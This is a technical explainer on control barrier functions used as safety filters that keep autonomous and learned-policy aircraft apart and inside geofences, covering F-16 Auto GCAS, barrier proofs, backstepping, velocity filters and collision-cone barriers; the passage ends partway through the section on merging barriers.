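# Control barrier functions for keeping autonomous aircraft apart and inside their boundaries, and their limits with learned policies

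## What does a control barrier function guarantee?

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function that a flight computer can use to keep an aircraft away from dangers its designers specified in advance, such as another aircraft or a geofence (a boundary the aircraft must not cross). It assigns every state of the aircraft a number that is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the edge of safety, and negative beyond it. Many times a second, the computer checks whether the pilot's latest command would make that number fall too fast. If it would, the computer replaces it with the nearest command that passes the check; otherwise, it leaves the command unchanged.

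The pilot, whether a person, an autopilot or a neural network, is called the "nominal controller", and the module that checks its commands is called the safety filter. The mathematics of the safety filter was developed largely for cars and robots, but aviation had already used supervisors between a pilot and the controls, an approach known as run-time assurance.

### Run-time assurance and the F-16

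The standard example is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed together. It is designed to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*).

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the turn became a dive and the F-16, flying at more than 400 knots, dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System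 (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) relays a count that made this the system's fourth confirmed save. Undated counts are higher, at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* and 12 saves and 13 pilots in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

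Auto GCAS works without any model of the pilot. The computer projects the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, from the aircraft's current position and speed. It starts the manoeuvre when that path meets the terrain plus a buffer. The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. The developers based the threshold on a 1995 study in which pilots flew at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Under the resulting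 criterion, an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

In commercial aviation, designers must show that the safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues judged that neural-network controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. A run-time assurance system, which supervises the nominal controller, has a much narrower task, because its design involves the safety limits and a way of staying within them but not the mission. Verifying it does not get harder as the nominal controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work each time they change that controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the nominal controller to begin with.

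The argument matters most for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A program tries commands, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward for good outcomes, and adjusts a neural network to increase that reward. The finished network, called a learned policy, maps observations, such as the aircraft's speed and the bearing of another aircraft, to commands. Its behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights, which contain no rule that a reviewer could read and check. Such controllers are no longer confined to simulators. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that by July 2026 the US Air Force had begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with F-16s modified so that AI agents can fly them.

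Auto GCAS takes full control of the aircraft from the pilot for a few seconds. This suits a rare emergency, but it works much less well when a controller's task keeps it near a limit for minutes, because each intervention overrides whatever the controller was doing. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of switching disruptive and contrasts it with filters that search for the safe command closest to the pilot's. Control barrier functions are a common way to build such a filter.

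### States, safe sets and invariance

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that together with the coming commands determines its motion. In the aircraft model of Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, the state has seven entries: three coordinates of position, the roll, pitch and yaw angles, and the speed. The input, written u, is the list of commands, here the forward acceleration and the rates of roll and pitch. Most of the theory assumes that the dynamics are control-affine, which means that they have the form

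dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

The term f(x) is the drift, which is how the state changes when every input is zero. The term g(x) gives the direction and strength of each input's effect on the state. Both can be arbitrarily nonlinear in x, but u appears only to the first power, which keeps the calculation inside the filter simple.

A designer chooses a function h of the state x so that h(x) ≥ 0 exactly when the safety requirement holds. The states where it holds form the safe set. For a flat geofence, Molnar and colleagues set h to the distance to the fence, which is negative on the far side, minus a margin (15 m in their simulations).

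A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the aircraft and its controller, so the controller must be specified first. A set is control invariant if some admissible controller, one that stays within the actuators' limits, can make it forward invariant.

The safe set need not be control invariant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still meets the requirement "do not touch the wall", but braking cannot prevent a collision. For a vehicle at distance d that approaches at speed v and can brake at no more than A, the stopping distance is v²/(2A). The largest control invariant set therefore consists of the states with d ≥ v²/(2A) and those in which the vehicle is stationary or moving away. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of all states that meet the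 requirement the constraint set, and reserve "safe set" for a forward invariant part of it. Much of the literature on barrier functions instead uses "safe set" for the states where h(x) ≥ 0, so h must be chosen to make that set control invariant.

### The barrier condition

The oldest result here dates from 1942, when Mitio Nagumo, a mathematician at the Imperial University of Osaka, asked when the solutions of a differential equation that begin in a given set must remain there. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), who both work for Boeing companies, translated his paper from German in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* because designers of safety-critical controllers now rely on it so heavily. In modern terms, the set h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0, provided that the gradient of h does not vanish there. The condition applies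 only at the edge of the set, where a trajectory must be moving along the edge or back inside.

Other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970, and researchers returned to it in the 2000s to prove the safety of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. They used barrier certificates, functions that define a boundary between the starting states and the unsafe ones that no trajectory can cross. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this history and shows that the conditions for a certificate reduce to Nagumo's on the boundary. A certificate verifies a system whose controller is already fixed. Researchers extended the approach to systems with inputs still to be chosen through viability theory, which studies the sets a controller can keep a system inside, and through a first "control" version of the certificate.

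Neither obvious way to turn these results into a filter works well. A filter that enforced Nagumo's condition literally would do nothing until the aircraft touched the fence, and would then require the closing speed to drop to zero at once. A filter that enforced dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, as the first control version in effect did, would be too restrictive, because an aircraft 50 km from the fence could never fly one metre nearer to it.

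The modern condition lies between the two. It lets h fall, but no faster than in proportion to its own value:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The barrier gain γ is a positive constant with the unit "per second". Far from the fence, h is large and the condition hardly restricts anything. At the fence, h is zero and the condition becomes Nagumo's.

To see why h cannot become negative, compare it with a quantity y that starts at the same value and falls as fast as the condition allows, dy/dt = −γy. That is the equation of exponential decay, and its solution y(t) = h(0)e^(−γt) shrinks for ever without reaching zero. It remains to show that h stays at or above y. Multiply h by the growing factor e^(γt) and differentiate the product:

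d/dt [h e^(γt)] = e^(γt) (dh/dt + γh) ≥ 0.

The bracket on the right is non-negative because that is precisely what the condition states. So the product never decreases, it never drops below its initial value h(0), and dividing by e^(γt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt).

If h(0) is zero or positive, h(t) is zero or positive at every later time. The argument does not depend on the system being an aircraft or on how the controller chooses its commands.

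The same inequality also applies when h(0) is negative. The right-hand side is then a negative number that rises towards zero, so an aircraft that a gust has pushed past the fence must move back towards it, provided that the filter can still meet the condition outside the fence. With γ = 0.1 per second, the bound on the overshoot halves about every seven seconds. Ames and colleagues consider this recovery a practical advantage of the method, since noise and modelling errors will sometimes force a real system out of the set.

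Researchers usually write the condition more generally as dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. With this freedom, the condition is in principle barely stricter than requiring that some controller can keep the system in the safe set. If such a controller exists, the set is closed and bounded, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the set's edge, then h satisfies the condition for some α. This can fail when the set is unbounded, and *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of an unbounded set that is forward invariant although no α works for it.

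### The smallest change to the command

A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region of interest, at least one admissible command satisfies the safety condition. Usually many do. In the 2016 paper, which took its examples from adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in cars, Ames and colleagues chose among them with a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The program enforced the safety condition as a hard constraint and relaxed the performance target whenever the two conflicted. A simpler version filters the output of an existing controller, making the smallest change to each command needed to meet the condition.

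minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x)

Here u_nom is the command from the nominal controller, ∇h is the gradient of h, and the left side of the constraint is dh/dt expanded by the chain rule. At any instant the state is fixed, so the constraint is a linear inequality in u. The permitted commands lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the filter projects u_nom onto that side.

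With one constraint and no limits on the input, nobody needs to run an optimiser, because the solution fits on two lines. Write a = ∇h·(f + g u_nom) + γh for the amount by which the nominal command satisfies the condition, or fails it if a is negative, and b = ∇h·g for the sensitivity of dh/dt to each input. Then

u = u_nom, if a ≥ 0;

u = u_nom − (a/‖b‖²) bᵀ, if a < 0.

The correction points in the direction that raises dh/dt most efficiently and is just large enough to turn the inequality into an equality. If b is zero, the inputs have no effect on dh/dt at that instant, and the second line would divide by zero. A valid barrier ensures that the second line is never used in this case, because at least one command must satisfy the condition, and when b is zero all commands satisfy it if one does. Molnar and colleagues also weight the inputs, since changing acceleration by one metre per second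 squared and changing roll rate by one radian per second are not comparable amounts of interference.

Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 m/s straight at a vertical geofence, and h is the distance d to the fence, with no margin. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the filter can set the closing speed v directly. Then dh/dt = −v, and the condition is v ≤ γd. With γ = 0.1 per second, the value in the simulations of Molnar and colleagues, the limit at 3,000 m is 300 m/s, so the command passes unchanged. At 2,000 m the limit is 200 m/s, and any closer the filter reduces the command. At 1,500 m, a = −200 + 150 = −50 and b = −1, so the filter cuts the command by 50 m/s to 150 m/s.

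| Distance to the fence | Closing speed after the filter | Time since the filter first acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 200 m/s | 0 s |
| 1,500 m | 150 m/s | 2.9 s |
| 1,000 m | 100 m/s | 6.9 s |
| 500 m | 50 m/s | 13.9 s |
| 100 m | 10 m/s | 30.0 s |

Without the filter, the aircraft would cross the fence ten seconds after passing the 2,000 m mark. With it, the distance to the fence follows the exponential curve from the proof and never reaches zero. The filter first intervenes at a distance of v/γ, so doubling the gain to 0.2 reduces that distance to 1,000 m and halving the gain increases it to 4,000 m. At any speed, this is 1/γ seconds before the aircraft would otherwise cross. A low gain produces early, gentle corrections but restricts airspace that the pilot may want to use, while a high gain delays the intervention and requires sharper corrections.

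The example assumes that the aircraft can slow to 50 m/s on request, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do. It reduces its closing speed by turning, and at 1,000 m from the fence it would have to be flying 60 degrees away from the head-on course. Whether 2,000 m leaves enough room for that turn depends on the aircraft's turning radius, which a barrier based only on distance does not include.

### What the guarantee rests on

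The central theorem, in the form that Ames and colleagues gave it in 2019, concerns a control barrier function whose gradient does not vanish on the edge of the safe set. Any controller that always satisfies the barrier condition, and whose commands vary without jumps as the state varies, makes the safe set forward invariant. (The technical requirement is Lipschitz continuity, a bound on how fast the command can change with the state. The 2016 version left the gradient requirement unstated, although its proof relied on it.)

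The theorem assumes nothing about the nominal controller. A filter that meets the theorem's hypotheses gives the same protection whether the commands come from a student pilot, a partly trained network or a saboteur, which makes the method attractive for learned policies. The theorem guarantees only the requirement that h encodes, so a barrier for the geofence does not keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Computer scientists distinguish safety, meaning that bad things do not happen, from liveness, meaning that good things eventually do. Forward invariance is a safety property, so an aircraft can satisfy the geofence barrier while circling inside the fence until its fuel runs low.

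Within that scope the guarantee is absolute, for all time and every nominal controller, as long as five premises hold:

1. **A safe start.** The aircraft must be inside the safe set, h ≥ 0, when the filter takes over. From outside, the mathematics offers at best a gradual return.

2. **A valid barrier.** At every state in the safe set, some command within the aircraft's limits must satisfy the condition. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large control invariant set the key challenge of the method. For barriers whose first derivative does not contain the input, Ames and colleagues in 2016 described design under input limits as an open question.

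3. **An accurate model.** The filter computes dh/dt from f and g, and the proof is about the system that those functions describe. If the real aircraft departs from them significantly, the guarantee in this form no longer applies, though weaker versions survive when the error has a known bound.

4. **A known state.** The filter needs the true position, speed and attitude, and for collision avoidance those of the other aircraft as well. The developers of Auto GCAS had to guard against a failed navigation unit that could make the system roll the aircraft inverted and pull towards the ground.

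5. **A command that arrives in time and takes effect.** The proof treats the command as continuously updated, whereas a computer recalculates it at intervals and holds it in between. The aircraft must then actually do what the filter has commanded.

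## How is a barrier built for an aircraft that must bank to turn?

The filter in the worked example set the closing speed directly. A fixed-wing aircraft has to turn instead, and it must roll first. The roll tilts the lift to one side, which bends the flight path over several seconds until the aircraft stops closing on the fence. A usable barrier has to account for this delay. Molnar and colleagues built three barriers for the same simulated aircraft, and it flew differently with each.

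### Seven states and three inputs

Their model is kinematic, which means that it describes motion without calculating the forces behind it. It is known as the 3D Dubins model. Write p_N, p_E and p_D for the north, east and down coordinates, φ, θ and ψ for the roll, pitch and heading (yaw) angles, and V for the speed. With forward acceleration A, roll rate P and pitch rate Q as inputs, the state changes as follows:

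dp_N/dt = V cos θ cos ψ

dp_E/dt = V cos θ sin ψ

dp_D/dt = −V sin θ

dφ/dt = P + tan θ (Q sin φ + R cos φ)

dθ/dt = Q cos φ − R sin φ

dψ/dt = (Q sin φ + R cos φ) / cos θ

dV/dt = A

These equations hold for any rigid body that moves in the direction of its nose. One more makes the body an aircraft:

R = (g/V) sin φ cos θ.

R is the turn rate, the rotation about the axis that points down through the aircraft's floor, and g is the acceleration of gravity. When the wings are level, sin φ is zero, so R is zero and the aircraft flies straight. Because R is not an input, the controller has to change it by commanding a roll rate and waiting for the roll angle φ to build up.

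In a steady level turn, the equations reduce to dψ/dt = (g/V) tan φ. At 200 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, the heading changes by 2.8 degrees per second. An aircraft flying straight at a fence therefore needs about 32 seconds to turn parallel to it, plus the time to roll.

Molnar and colleagues reduce the full equations of flight to these seven by assuming that the nose points exactly along the flight path, that no side force acts on the aircraft, and that the aircraft reaches any commanded rotation rate instantly. They also assume, in effect, that the wing always supplies exactly the lift the manoeuvre needs. The model therefore has no stall, and nothing in it prevents V from falling towards zero, which matters for the first of the three barriers.

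### Why a distance is not yet a barrier

Both safety requirements concern position alone. For another aircraft at position r_i, the natural choice of h is the distance to it minus a collision radius ρ_i, which covers the size of both aircraft and any extra buffer:

h = ‖r − r_i‖ − ρ_i.

The geofence keeps its signed distance minus a margin. For a flat fence through the point r_f, with a unit vector n pointing to the permitted side, this is

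h = n·(r − r_f) − ρ.

The simulations use a collision radius of 30 m. For the fence, the rate of change is dh/dt = n·v, where v is the aircraft's velocity. For the other aircraft, dh/dt is the relative velocity v − v_i measured along the line between the two.

Neither rate contains A, P or Q, because a command changes the acceleration immediately but the velocity only a moment later. In the running example, the filter had to cut the closing speed by 50 m/s at 1,500 m from the fence, which no real command can do instantly. The sensitivity b in the filter's formula is zero everywhere, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Neither distance therefore meets the definition of a control barrier function for this aircraft, and Molnar and colleagues call them candidates.

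The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before an input appears. With several inputs, this number can differ from one to the next, so *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with Multiple Control Inputs* (Xiao, Cassandras and colleagues, 2022) defines a relative degree set, which lists the number for each input. For the aircraft, the second derivative of distance contains the acceleration A and the pitch rate Q, so both have relative degree 2. It also contains the turn rate R, which depends on the roll angle, but the roll rate P appears only in the third derivative, so its relative degree is 3.

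### The extended barrier and the aircraft that stops

The standard remedy for a relative degree of two is to build a new barrier from the old condition. If dh/dt ≥ −γ_p h is what keeps the aircraft safe, then the quantity to hold above zero is

h_e = h + (1/γ_p) dh/dt.

Molnar and colleagues call h_e an extended barrier. It is one of the high-order barriers that Xiao and Belta (2019) developed for any number of differentiations in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*. Because h_e contains the velocity, its derivative contains the acceleration, and the filter can enforce dh_e/dt ≥ −γh_e. The safety argument applies the earlier proof twice. The filter keeps h_e at or above zero, which means that dh/dt ≥ −γ_p h, so h stays at or above zero too. The aircraft must start with both h and h_e non-negative. If γ_p = 0.1 and an aircraft is flying straight at the fence at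 200 m/s from 1,500 m inside it, h is positive but h_e is −500 m, so the guarantee does not cover it.

When both gains equal γ, the condition becomes

d²h/dt² + 2γ dh/dt + γ²h ≥ 0.

At a constant closing speed v, this first fails when h = 2v/γ. The extended filter therefore steps in 2/γ seconds before the aircraft would reach the fence, twice as early as the filter that could set the speed directly. In the running example that is at 4,000 m. If the nominal controller keeps asking for 200 m/s straight ahead, the inequality becomes an equation with a known solution, and the aircraft moves as follows:

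| Time since the filter first acted | Distance to the fence | Speed | Commanded deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 m | 200 m/s | 0 m/s² |
| 10 s | 2,207 m | 147 m/s | 7.4 m/s² |
| 20 s | 1,083 m | 81 m/s | 5.4 m/s² |
| 30 s | 498 m | 40 m/s | 3.0 m/s² |
| 40 s | 220 m | 18 m/s | 1.5 m/s² |

The aircraft never reaches the boundary, and it brakes gently at first. But a fast jet would stall well before slowing to 40 m/s.

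In simulation, the extended barrier kept the controlled aircraft clear of a second aircraft. Molnar and colleagues set both gains to 0.1 and gave the controlled aircraft a straight course east at 161 m/s. The second aircraft started 3,048 m to the south with the same eastward speed and a northward speed of 122 m/s, so the two would have met after 25 seconds if both had held their courses. The filter made the controlled aircraft accelerate and climb, then let it return to its original course. This manoeuvre resulted from the barrier condition and the weights on the inputs, and was not explicitly programmed. Under those weights, a correction of 6 m/s² in acceleration counts as much as one of 0.6 radians per second in roll rate or 0.1 radians per second in pitch rate.

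The aircraft never rolled or turned, although the threat came from the side. This is because h_e depends on position and velocity, and velocity depends on speed, pitch and heading but not on roll angle. The first derivative of h_e therefore contains A and Q but not P, so the filter always passes the nominal roll command unchanged.

This defect is serious at a vertical fence, because the aircraft cannot climb over it and the filter, unable to start a turn, can only brake. In the geofence simulation, the filter slowed the aircraft until it stopped in mid-air before the fence. Molnar and colleagues count this as a failure because no aeroplane can do it, even though it satisfies the barrier condition at every instant. The proof is correct for the model, in which an aircraft can hover. A minimum-speed requirement would rule out the stop, but the filter still could not start a turn. Close to the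 fence, there could then be no command that satisfies both the speed requirement and the barrier condition.

The same gap exists on the ground, but it does less harm there because a robot or a taxiing aircraft can stop and wait. Xiao and colleagues use a wheeled robot whose inputs are a driving force and an angular acceleration. Its distance to an obstacle has relative degree 2 for the force and 3 for the angular acceleration, so a second-order barrier can only brake the robot, not steer it. *Safe Reference Tracking and Collision Avoidance for Taxiing Aircraft* (2024) uses the same kind of barrier, so any turn has to come from the nominal command.

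Xiao and colleagues also propose a solution, which treats the driving force as an extra state of the system and its rate of change as the new input. This input and the steering then appear together in the third derivative, so the filter can use both. But the designer must tune three nested conditions instead of two and add barriers to keep the force within its bounds. A simpler alternative rewrites the safety requirement so that it contains all the inputs from the start, but it works only for certain classes of vehicle.

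### Backstepping brings in the roll

Molnar and colleagues chose backstepping instead, a method engineers had long used to stabilise systems built in layers. *Safe Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Ong and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to safety. The designer first treats a state in the lower layer as if it were an input and works out what value it should have. The designer then chooses the real inputs to bring the state close to that value. For the aircraft, this state is the turn rate R.

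The construction has three steps. The first applies a safety filter to the extended barrier as if the aircraft could accelerate in any direction, and obtains a safe acceleration a_s. The second converts a_s into a safe turn rate R_s, by taking the part of a_s that points towards the right wing and dividing it by the speed. The third subtracts a penalty for the difference between the safe turn rate and the actual one:

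h_b = h_e − (1/(2μ)) (R_s − R)².

The scaling constant μ is positive, so the penalty can only lower the value, and h_b ≤ h_e. If the filter keeps h_b at or above zero, h_e and the distance to the fence also stay at or above zero. The penalty makes h_b depend on the roll angle, through R. The derivative of h_b therefore includes the roll rate P, so the filter can roll the aircraft to bring R closer to R_s.

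In the simulations μ is 10⁻⁴, so a difference of 0.1 radians per second between the two turn rates lowers the barrier value by 50 m. A smaller μ increases this penalty and shrinks the set of allowed starting states. R_s must also be differentiable, because its rate of change appears in the condition. The first step therefore uses a smoothed filter, in which a curve replaces the sharp switch between passing and correcting a command.

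Molnar and colleagues also tested this barrier on a harder task, in which the aircraft had to avoid the crossing aircraft and stay inside a geofence made of two geometric planes. They merged the separate requirements into one barrier before backstepping, to avoid repeating the calculation for each. The aircraft accelerated, pitched up and turned left to avoid the other aircraft, then turned right to stay inside the fence. Its distances from the other aircraft and both planes remained above their margins. The filter kept correcting the nominal commands while the aircraft flew along the boundary, because the original course led through the fence.

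The original course met the two planes at shallow angles, about 14 and 27 degrees. The running example is less favourable because the aircraft flies at right angles to the fence. If its wings are level and all directions of acceleration are weighted equally, as in the simulations, the safe acceleration points straight backwards. It has no sideways part, so R_s is zero. R is also zero, so the penalty and its derivative are zero and the roll rate drops out of the condition. The filter then brakes just as the extended barrier does. Turning left and turning right would be equally good, and nothing in the formula favours either.

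A gust or a slight heading error would break this tie, and the formula would then turn the aircraft in the correct direction, but weakly at first. When the aircraft is one degree off the head-on course, a safe acceleration of 7.4 m/s² corresponds to a turn rate of only about 0.0006 radians per second, so the aircraft would brake far more than it turned. A designer who expects head-on approaches would need to break the tie deliberately, for instance with a nominal controller that has already begun to turn the aircraft.

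The other drawback is complexity, because R_s depends on the extended barrier, its gains, the smoothing and the aircraft's attitude, and the filter needs the derivative of the whole expression. Molnar and colleagues describe the calculation as lengthy. The filter also depends on the model, since every term in the calculation comes from the equations of motion. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) extends the method to disturbances that enter the system where no input acts, which makes model errors of this kind easier to bound.

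### Filtering the velocity and leaving the rest to the autopilot

The third approach relies on the autopilot that most aircraft already have, which can follow a commanded velocity and handles the roll needed to turn. The filter treats velocity as the input, so that dr/dt = v, and the plain distances become valid barriers. It takes the nominal controller's velocity command, finds a nearby safe velocity, v_s, and passes v_s to the autopilot. Molnar and colleagues call the approach model-free because the filter contains none of the equations of flight.

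An autopilot follows a command with some error, so the condition on the safe velocity is stricter than before:

∇h·v_s ≥ −γ_p h + σ‖∇h‖²

for a fence or another obstacle that does not move. If the other aircraft moves, the left side also includes the effect of its motion on h. The constant σ buys room for tracking errors, and the guarantee holds if the autopilot removes those errors faster than the barrier gain lets h shrink. For a flat fence the gradient has length one, so with σ = 3 the extra term is simply 3 m/s. In the running example, the limit on the closing speed changes from 0.1d to 0.1d − 3. The filter first acts at 2,030 m instead of 2,000 m, and it holds the commanded velocity to a line 30 m short of the fence.

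The designer can also choose how the filter balances turning against slowing. In the simulations, the filter penalizes a change of velocity at right angles to the desired course four times as heavily as an equal change along it. This weighting does not help an aircraft that flies exactly head-on, because the correction still points straight back and the autopilot receives a command to slow down.

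On the same task, with the crossing aircraft and the two-plane fence, the velocity filter kept the aircraft safe. This time the aircraft slowed and turned but stayed at its original height. Both aircraft were flying at the same height and the filter's equations did not include gravity, so nothing in them favored going over or under.

The velocity filter is much easier to derive than the backstepping barrier, and engineers can add it without altering the low-level controller that keeps the aircraft stable. However, v_s may be hard for the aircraft to reach. In the simulation, following it took larger inputs than the backstepping filter had used, and Molnar and colleagues found it hard to tune the filter so that the commands were easy to follow. They therefore lean towards backstepping where the size of the inputs matters. This comparison covers only one scenario with one set of gains, and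 a different autopilot might narrow the difference.

None of the three conditions includes a limit on acceleration, roll rate or pitch rate, so the filter searches over all commands, including ones that no aircraft could carry out. An engineer could cap the commands at the actuators' limits, or add those limits to the optimisation and relax the barrier condition when the two conflict, but Molnar and colleagues point out that either step loses the formal guarantee. They instead adjusted the parameters until the angles and inputs stayed within reasonable bounds in their simulated scenarios. A faster intruder or a later warning than in those scenarios could still require commands beyond the aircraft's limits. Molnar and colleagues tuned the backstepping filter in the same way when they tried it on a detailed model of the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues later flew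 barrier functions.

### Cones, times and plans

Other researchers avoid the second differentiation by putting velocity into the barrier from the start. For two vehicles that hold their velocities, a collision happens only if the relative velocity points into a cone around the line between them. Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Control Barrier Functions in Dynamic UAVs for Kinematic Obstacle Avoidance*, turn this collision cone into a barrier for quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. With p for the position of the obstacle relative to the vehicle, w for the rate of change of p, and r for the safety radius, it is

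h = p·w + ‖w‖ √(‖p‖² − r²).

The first term is negative when the two are getting closer, and h is negative exactly when w points into the cone. Tayal and colleagues proved this is a valid barrier for their quadrotor model and used it to fly a 27-gram drone past fixed and moving obstacles.

They compare the cone with a high-order barrier of the same form, but with a constant k in place of the relative speed ‖w‖, and conclude that the cone is less conservative. The formulas show that this is true only when the relative speed is greater than k. When it is less than k, the cone is more conservative. The cone also does not account for closing speed or distance, so two aircraft on a collision course are outside its safe set even when they are 50 km apart.

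Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu (2026), in *SC3BF*, address this weakness by shifting the cone, so that a vehicle may approach an obstacle at a rate that grows with the distance and with its own speed. In their simulations, a small wheeled vehicle had to cross a field of moving obstacles:

| Barrier | Runs that reached the goal, 20 obstacles | 50 obstacles | 100 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision cone | 22% | 6% | 0% |
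| Parabolic region in place of the cone | 84% | 48% | 17% |
| Shifted cone | 92% | 67% | 27% |

A run counted as a failure if the vehicle hit something, ran out of time or reached a state in which the filter found no permitted command. Even the best barrier failed in most runs with 100 obstacles. The proof for the shifted cone covers one obstacle at a time.

These results do not carry over directly to an aircraft, because the wheeled vehicle steers without banking and may stop. The cone and shifted-cone barriers depend on position and velocity but not roll, so in the seven-state model their first derivatives would again not contain the roll rate. *Safety-Critical Control of Nonholonomic Vehicles in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* (Haraldsen, Wiig and colleagues, 2023) uses one barrier for speed and another for steering, but it also treats the turning rate as a direct input.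 To use any of these barriers, an aircraft would need backstepping or a capable autopilot.

A third group measures danger in seconds. Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, define h as the time another aircraft would need to reach this one if it tried to, minus a minimum reaction time. The usual time to collision assumes that both aircraft fly straight on. In three dimensions it is almost always infinite, because two straight paths rarely meet. The time a pursuer would need is finite whenever the pursuer is faster and can manoeuvre freely.

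A simulation of eight aircraft crossing a sphere of airspace 7.5 km wide for 50,000 seconds compared the time barrier with a high-order distance barrier, with both tuned. Without pursuers, there were 0.012 collisions per 100 seconds with the time barrier and 0.034 with the distance barrier, and each aircraft reached about three times as many waypoints with the time barrier. With three pursuers faster than the aircraft they chased, the rates rose to 2.54 with the time barrier and 5.08 with the distance barrier. The time barrier was clearly better at distinguishing harmless neighbours from dangerous ones, but neither barrier came close to preventing every collision.

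The test favours any barrier that relies on quick turns, because heading rate is a direct input, so the aircraft need not roll first, and because the limit on that rate is high, at 0.4 radians per second. At the cruising speed of 250 m/s, turning at that limit means a sideways acceleration of about ten times gravity. The guarantee is also weaker than the formula suggests, because a neural network estimates the time to collision for one assumed style of pursuit, and the estimate can be too long or too short. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues do not establish when the aircraft's limited controls can satisfy the barrier condition.

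A planner can also produce the turn. The filters described so far respond only to the current state, so they begin a turn only when the barrier condition requires it. *Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Arenas-Uribe, Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2026) uses a similar seven-state model and the same kind of extended position barrier, which still does not include the roll angle. Its controller plans ten seconds ahead and applies the barrier condition throughout the plan, so the plan can include a roll now to prepare for a turn later. Further barriers limit the roll angle to 50 degrees and keep the airspeed between 2 and 20 m/s.

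In 16 simulated flights through a small airspace with obstacles, this controller reached every target. An ordinary filter behind a nominal controller that steered for the goal did too, in almost the same average time, 14.9 seconds against 14.7. A planner that ignored the barrier, with a filter added afterwards, reached only 12 and circled near the goal in the other four flights. The first controller needed the smallest safety corrections but used the most control effort. In the one flight that Arenas-Uribe and colleagues examine in detail, it stayed in the interior of the safe set, while the other two spent part of the time on the edge, where a small error can break a constraint. The flights are weak evidence about the aircraft that stops at the fence, because a minimum airspeed of 2 m/s lets the simulated aircraft almost hover.

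## What happens when several aircraft and boundaries must be respected at once?

A designer can give the filter's optimiser a separate barrier condition for each requirement, but then the two-line solution no longer applies and the computation grows with the number of aircraft. Merging the requirements into one function, as Molnar and colleagues did for their intruder and two fence planes, keeps the two-line solution.

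### Merging barriers with AND and OR

Suppose each requirement has its own function, h₁ to h_N, which is non-negative when the requirement is met. The minimum of these functions is non-negative exactly when all of them are, so it represents AND. This suits an aircraft that must respect two fences and avoid an intruder. The maximum is non-negative when at least one function is, so it represents OR. This suits a rectangular no-fly zone, because the aircraft is safe if it is left of the zone, right of it, short of it or beyond it.

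Designers can nest AND and OR operations. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) simulates a vehicle that must reach a goal past three rectangular obstacles. Molnar and Ames join the four sides of each obstacle with OR and the three obstacles with AND, which merges twelve functions into one. A geofence with an inward corner also needs OR, because the permitted region is a union of simpler regions.

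The exact minimum has a kink wherever the smallest function changes from one to another. Its gradient jumps there, and the filter's command can jump with it. Molnar and Ames therefore replace the minimum with a smooth function:

h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_N)).

The smoothing parameter κ has the unit "per metre" when the individual functions are distances. The sum in the brackets is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the smallest h_i, and at most N times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by −κ gives

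min h_i − ln(N)/κ ≤ h ≤ min h_i.

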